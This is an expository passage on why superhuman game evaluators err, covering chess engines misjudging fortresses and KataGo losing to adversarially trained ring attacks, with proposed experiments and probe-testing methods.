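| Queen, two rooks | One bishop | 27 | Yes |
| Queen, two rooks | Two bishops | 30 | No |
| Queen, two rooks | One bishop, three pawns | 30 | Yes |
| Queen, two rooks | One bishop, four pawns | 31 | No |
| Three rooks | One bishop | 23 | Yes |
| Three rooks | Two bishops | 26 | No |

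The second bishop seems to matter more than total material, which can't be the whole explanation because Stockfish is right when Black has 27 points and wrong when Black has 26. Two freely moving bishops allow many more sequences of moves than one, so a search takes much longer to show that none of them makes progress.

Material seems to determine which side Stockfish favours when it errs. In another variation, Zahavy and colleagues gave White enough extra bishops to be ahead in material. The position was still a draw, but Stockfish now evaluated it as winning for White.

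### An evaluation that stops rising

Guid and Bratko proposed a way to detect fortresses without changing the evaluation. Searching deeper in a won position should reveal more progress and raise the score, whereas in a fortress the score stays high but flat because there is no progress to find.

Guid and Bratko's main example is a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. Hazai, in a lost position, offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian, playing White, took it, Hazai recaptured with a pawn, and within a few moves the pawns had locked and White's queen could not get in. Guid and Bratko report that every leading program of 2012 also took the queen, although White could have won by leaving it and manoeuvring against a weak pawn. In the resulting fortress, the engine Rybka evaluated White as almost seven pawns ahead, and this score changed by no more than 0.06 between search depths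 of 2 and 20 half-moves.

Rybka and a second engine, Houdini, produced similarly flat scores in twelve fortresses from an endgame manual. But the study has no matching set of won positions, and two of Guid and Bratko's examples show that a flat score doesn't prove a draw. An older Rybka gave the same score, 4.92, to every won position with king and rook against king once it searched at least four half-moves deep. In another position, the scores of the top-ranked moves stay flat, yet White can win by sacrificing two of his three pawns to break through. Guid and Bratko found this win by scoring every legal move separately and looking for one whose score kept rising.

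### How current engines judge fortresses

Leela's newer networks sometimes recognise a fortress without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer game in which Leela reached a draw from a lost position by building one. At the critical moment, their largest network gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and, without any search, puts the chance of a draw at 76.3% and of a loss at 21.5%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated the position as seven pawns in its favour. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate a score above +3 with a winning chance of over 99%.

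A second example from the same work is closer to a controlled test. Black is to move and can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn. The network gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 5.6% chance of losing. Removing White's pawn on b2 increases Black's material lead but lets the rook escape, and Black's winning chance falls to 17.1%, while the losing chance barely changes. A fixed weight on material would have raised Black's winning chance. Monroe and Chalmers picked both positions to illustrate their network's strengths, so neither shows how often it gets such cases right.

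The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports a similar game from April 2025. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress in a position that Stockfish evaluated as almost certainly won. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

Leela also misjudges fortresses. In *a bug in stockfish?*, a forum thread from May 2025, Blass posted a position in which Black has a rook for three pawns but cannot break through. Stockfish evaluated it as about two pawns better for Black. Another user, Peter Martan, tried Leela, which gave Black an advantage of 1.00 after 44 million positions and the same after 123 million. This is the flat pattern that Guid and Bratko describe. He then had the two engines play the position out. Stockfish's score reached 0.00 on move 44 and Leela's came within 0.05 of it on move 47, when the fifty-move limit was a few moves away.

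The Stockfish team announced version 18 in 2026, saying that the engine now evaluates fortresses significantly better, but gave no figures. The team credits improvements to the search, including a method that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found while searching. Better evaluations therefore do not necessarily mean that the engine's network has learned to recognise fortresses.

Developers have had little reason to work on the problem. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *generalisation isn't actually that important*, detecting fortresses has not been worth the added complexity. An engine can also defend well while misjudging its position, in which case the error doesn't lower its score in test games. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, writes that a computer given White in the Penrose position will find the right moves and draw while evaluating the position as lost. Similarly,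 Martan (2026), in *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, reports that in a composed drawing puzzle Leela ranks the correct first move highest at once but doesn't evaluate the position as a draw until its search reaches a move nine turns later.

### When the side with less wins

Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study from the late 1970s, is close to a fortress in reverse. White starts five points of material behind, gives up a knight, promotes a pawn and immediately loses the new queen. White then has a bishop and a pawn against two knights, a bishop and four pawns, but wins because Black's king is caught at the edge of the board.

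Maharaj and colleagues compared Stockfish with Leela on the puzzle, and Stockfish did better. The two engines search in very different ways, so the comparison can't show whether Leela's weaker result came from its value head or its search.

In other positions, material is irrelevant because the result depends on whose turn it is. In zugzwang, a player would be safe if he could pass, but every legal move makes his position worse. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, constructed a chess position of this type that imitates Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. The player who runs out of harmless pawn moves first loses.

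| White's move | Leela's policy | White's winning chance after the move, from the value head |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a4 (loses) | 50.4% | 18.4% |
| Pawn to c4 (wins) | 20.7% | 90.3% |

The policy head ranks a losing move above the right one, but the value head rates the right one clearly higher, so search corrects the mistake after three positions. In another example, White can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen. The policy head gives the sacrifice a probability of only 16%, but the value head rates White's chances at 79% after it and 36% after the knight move that the policy head ranks first, so the value head's estimate again does not follow the piece count.

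Leela's policy and value heads both failed in a position from a game against Stockfish where White has a forced mate in five. The policy head preferred another move, and the value head put White's chances at 64.5% after that move and 63.5% after the winning one, so its estimates did not steer the search toward the mate. Leela missed the mate even after searching a million positions.

Zhou and Riis also trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Whether a Nim position is won depends on a parity calculation, such as whether the number of heaps with a single counter is odd or even. Hiding one heap can make the rest of the position useless for predicting the winner, whereas part of a chess board still gives some indication of who is ahead. On larger Nim boards, the value network did no better than guessing. A value head can therefore fail because the correct function is hard to learn, even when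 there is no misleading proxy such as material.

### Three explanations for a wrong value

Before explaining a wrong value, one has to check that it is wrong as a forecast of how the player's games would end. The briefly trained AlphaZero gave all of White's moves in the Penrose position about the same probability. A player who chose at random among seven moves, three of them losing, would survive ten moves less than 1% of the time, so "White loses" would be an accurate forecast for that player. It would be a wrong forecast for an engine that reliably holds the draw.

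The remaining errors may arise because the value head learned a proxy such as material. Stockfish's evaluations fit this explanation best, since they favour the side with more material. The evidence from AlphaZero and Leela mostly counts against a simple version of it. The briefly trained AlphaZero erred in favour of the weaker side, and a Leela network lowered its evaluation of Black's position when Black gained a pawn.

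The number of relevant training examples explains more of AlphaZero's results. With the same amount of search, full training raised its score from 4% to 41%, and starting training games from the test positions raised even the briefly trained version's score to 96%. Early resignation could keep such examples scarce. But the improvement doesn't rule out that the network relied on a proxy, because training on these positions would correct that too. The network's failure to generalise from one family of fortresses to another could mean that it had only learned some exceptions.

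The need for long calculation probably explains why a second bishop affects Stockfish. It may also explain Leela's weaker result on Plaskett's puzzle, where White wins only after giving up a knight and a newly promoted queen. But it explains little of fully trained AlphaZero's trouble with fortresses, because a hundred times more search raised the score by only about four percentage points.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the material. In the Penrose position, the queen on a5 can't move, and neither could a rook or a bishop on that square. Replacing the queen with a bishop removes six points of Black's material but doesn't change either side's legal moves or the result. Researchers could collect many positions like this, with White as the stronger side in half of them, and read the value head's output before any search. They would also play out games from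 each version to check that the average result is the same. If the value consistently shifts towards the defender when a trapped piece is replaced with a weaker one, the value head is using material even where it doesn't affect the result.

Researchers could test the other two explanations by varying training and search separately. They could train copies of the network on self-play from 1, 5 and 20 families of fortresses and test each copy on families it had never seen. If the errors shrink steadily as the number of families grows, the original network had seen too few examples. If they shrink mainly with more search, or when play starts from a later position in the solution, the problem is calculation. More than one explanation may hold for the same network, since too few examples can explain why an error survives training and reliance on material can explain which side the error favours.

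## Go positions where a superhuman evaluator is wrong

KataGo plays Go well above the level of any human, but some wrong evaluations make it lose to a program that weak amateurs can beat. These errors are much more serious than a chess engine's misjudgment of a fortress, since the engine can misjudge the position for a hundred moves and still draw the game.

### Life, death and the score

A group with two eyes is alive, but a group without them can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, each side races to fill the other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

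The result often depends on these fights. If a Black group of 30 stones dies, its 30 points become White's, so the margin shifts by 60 points. Strong players often win by only a few points. A value head therefore can't predict results well without estimating which large groups will survive, often long before either player captures any stones.

### Endgames with exact answers

Late in a game, when the large groups are settled, only small boundary fights remain. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on endgames of this kind that a solver can work out exactly. The solver splits the board into independent areas, calculates the value of a move in each, and searches further only when it can't rank the moves directly.

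The hardest positions are 22 puzzles from a mathematics book on Go. White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna and Müller also used versions with the areas more clearly separated, positions from perfect play of nine of these, and simplified variants of one puzzle. They compared a strong KataGo network with a small, weak one. Their counts, averaged over five runs, give these error rates:

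| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 search steps | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 60% | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| Separated versions | 22 | 65% | 59% | 38% | 24% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 22% | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| Variants of one puzzle | 371 | 4% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have one or two.

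More search did not always help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 steps, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 steps, then switched to a losing one as the search went deeper. Its estimated chance of winning stayed high for the losing moves too, so the search could not distinguish them from winning ones. In another puzzle, it estimated the chance of winning at below 40% for every move, including the only one that wins.

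Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of open points that are worth nearly the same amount. KataGo often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. Its win estimates for winning and losing moves are similar, which suggests that the network hasn't learned such fine differences rather than that it favors capturing stones. These errors involve very small amounts, in puzzles built so that every half point matters.

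### A ring that looks safe

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues found much larger errors by training an attacker to beat KataGo. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

An earlier attacker exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. Playing without search, KataGo passed while stray enemy stones still stood in its territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and that territory didn't count under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 135 points on average, with a probability above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games.

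The researchers blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness. The attacker places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then encloses from outside and captures.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
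| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching more positions helps KataGo avoid these errors, but does not always prevent them. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers returned to KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten lost games. With 500,000 positions, it found a winning move in eight of them that it had missed with 1,600. In five positions from games against a stronger attacker, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

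For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring of stones until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, although a professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

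### Why the ring itself is to blame

The attacker's games are strange in many ways, so the ring might have been incidental. To check this, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. Their edits kept every group's status and the best next moves the same, and changed the score little or not at all. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and edited boards completely differently.

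The researchers also compared the activations for such pairs. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring broke. The same channels differed between the original network and one trained on ring positions. When the ring was already open, moving a stone had no such effect. These channels are linked to the failure, but nobody patched them, so they may only reflect an error that arises in earlier layers.

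KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposes a mechanism in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone along the group. This works for a line or a branching shape, where each total stops at an end, but a ring has no end at which to stop.

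In a made-up example, a ring of 12 stones has three liberties, each touching one stone. After 24 steps, the liberty counts have travelled around the ring twice in each direction, so each stone has a count of 12. A line of 12 stones with the same three liberties gets the correct count of 3. The network would therefore treat the ring as if it had plenty of liberties when it is nearly captured.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it has already counted. Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training provides little pressure to learn this. He is more than 70% confident that this explanation is roughly right. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that the shortcut often gives the right answer even for rings. A ring's stones connect the long way round, so two eyes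 that would fail in an ordinary group can keep it alive.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three remedies by training a new attacker against each. KataGo's developers had been using the first since December 2022, starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent). For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the current attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program by self-play with a transformer in place of the convolutional network.

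| Defended network | New attacker's win rate, 4,096 positions per move | 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the network had trained on. But each new attacker found another kind of ring, with a different size, location or inner group. A human who can handle one kind can handle the others too, usually by capturing the small group inside before the opponent captures the ring. The networks seem to have learned particular rings, much as AlphaZero learned particular families of chess fortresses.

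One attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones and then be unable to recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but the attack weakened sharply when KataGo searched more.

The transformer is the most informative test of Wu's explanation because it doesn't have to pass totals between neighbours, yet it can still misjudge rings. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a ring position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 positions. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause, although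 a transformer could also learn a shortcut that fails on rings if its training games rarely contain them.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. KataGo (2026) announced its first official release with transformer support on 29 July, describing the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and began using them for self-play in late August. No published study appears to have tested these networks on rings. They may do better than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which was much weaker and had not trained on ring positions, but switching to a transformer is not by itself a reason to expect the weakness to disappear.

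In ordinary play, even the best humans need a head start. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, faced KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He lost the first game but won the match 2–1, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). The former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately absurd moves, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The method he describes resembles the ring attack, but his remark is not a test of a current network.

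### What a probe for living groups would miss

A probe for living groups could hide this failure, just as a probe for material can look nearly perfect when sacrifices are rare. If researchers tested the probe on one position from each of many ordinary games, it could be wrong about every ring that matters and, by Wu's estimate, lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. They would reasonably report that KataGo has the human concept of a living group, even though its concept differs from ours on rings.

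Wu reports that ELF OpenGo badly misjudges rings of stones, yet Tomlin and colleagues' probes for board patterns such as eyes scored almost perfectly on it. The probe results were correct but did not reveal the problem, because recognising an eye is only part of judging whether a group will live.

Researchers need to test on positions where the human concept and likely shortcuts give different results, since more games of the same kind wouldn't help. They can construct these positions by hand, as with the broken rings, or search for them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes one search for models that generate game moves. At each turn, an attacker picks the legal move that makes a probe's reconstruction of the board most inaccurate. A version for Go could look for positions where the output of a probe for living groups differs from an exact calculation.

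KataGo allows an even more direct check because one of its heads predicts who will own each point. If that head assigns a doomed ring's points to KataGo, the network wrongly predicts that the ring will survive. If it assigns them to the opponent while the value stays high, the network contains the information that the ring will die, but the value head isn't using it.

### A wrong belief or a different objective

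KataGo's value head gives a 99% chance of winning even though KataGo's ring of stones will be captured. There are two possible explanations. The value head may estimate the chance of winning but rely on an incorrect prediction that the ring will survive. Or it may track something that usually accompanies winning but doesn't here, such as territory or large connected groups.

The edited positions are the best evidence that KataGo represents something about the board incorrectly. Opening the ring barely changes the territory or the sizes of the groups, so a value head that tracked either should barely change its output, but the evaluation changes completely. Wu also found that KataGo evaluates similar surrounded groups correctly when the surrounding stones don't link back to themselves. The error is limited to one fact about the board, and a plausible shortcut in counting would produce it.

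Rings are very rare when KataGo plays itself. If its value head responded to the edits just because it rates positions with rings more highly, KataGo should build them often.

Other evidence is less useful for telling the explanations apart. More search often corrects the mistake, but a program whose only objective was territory would also save a large group once its search found the capture. Training on ring positions improves the predictions, but as with fortresses, it could also correct a wrong objective.

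The training results indicate that KataGo's estimates for ring positions were often wrong even as forecasts of self-play. This had been in doubt because the value head forecasts games between copies of KataGo, and if neither copy detects the threat to a ring, the ring may survive. A 99% estimate could then be accurate for self-play but wrong against an opponent that detects the threat. Wu reports that within two months of adding games that started from ring positions, the network's value predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these cases, so the results of those games must often have contradicted the earlier estimates.

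KataGo's training never rewarded an objective such as "win, but count doomed rings as safe", because a game lost through a captured ring counted as a loss like any other. The observations alone can't rule out that objective, since it predicts the same moves and values as a program that plays to win but miscounts liberties.
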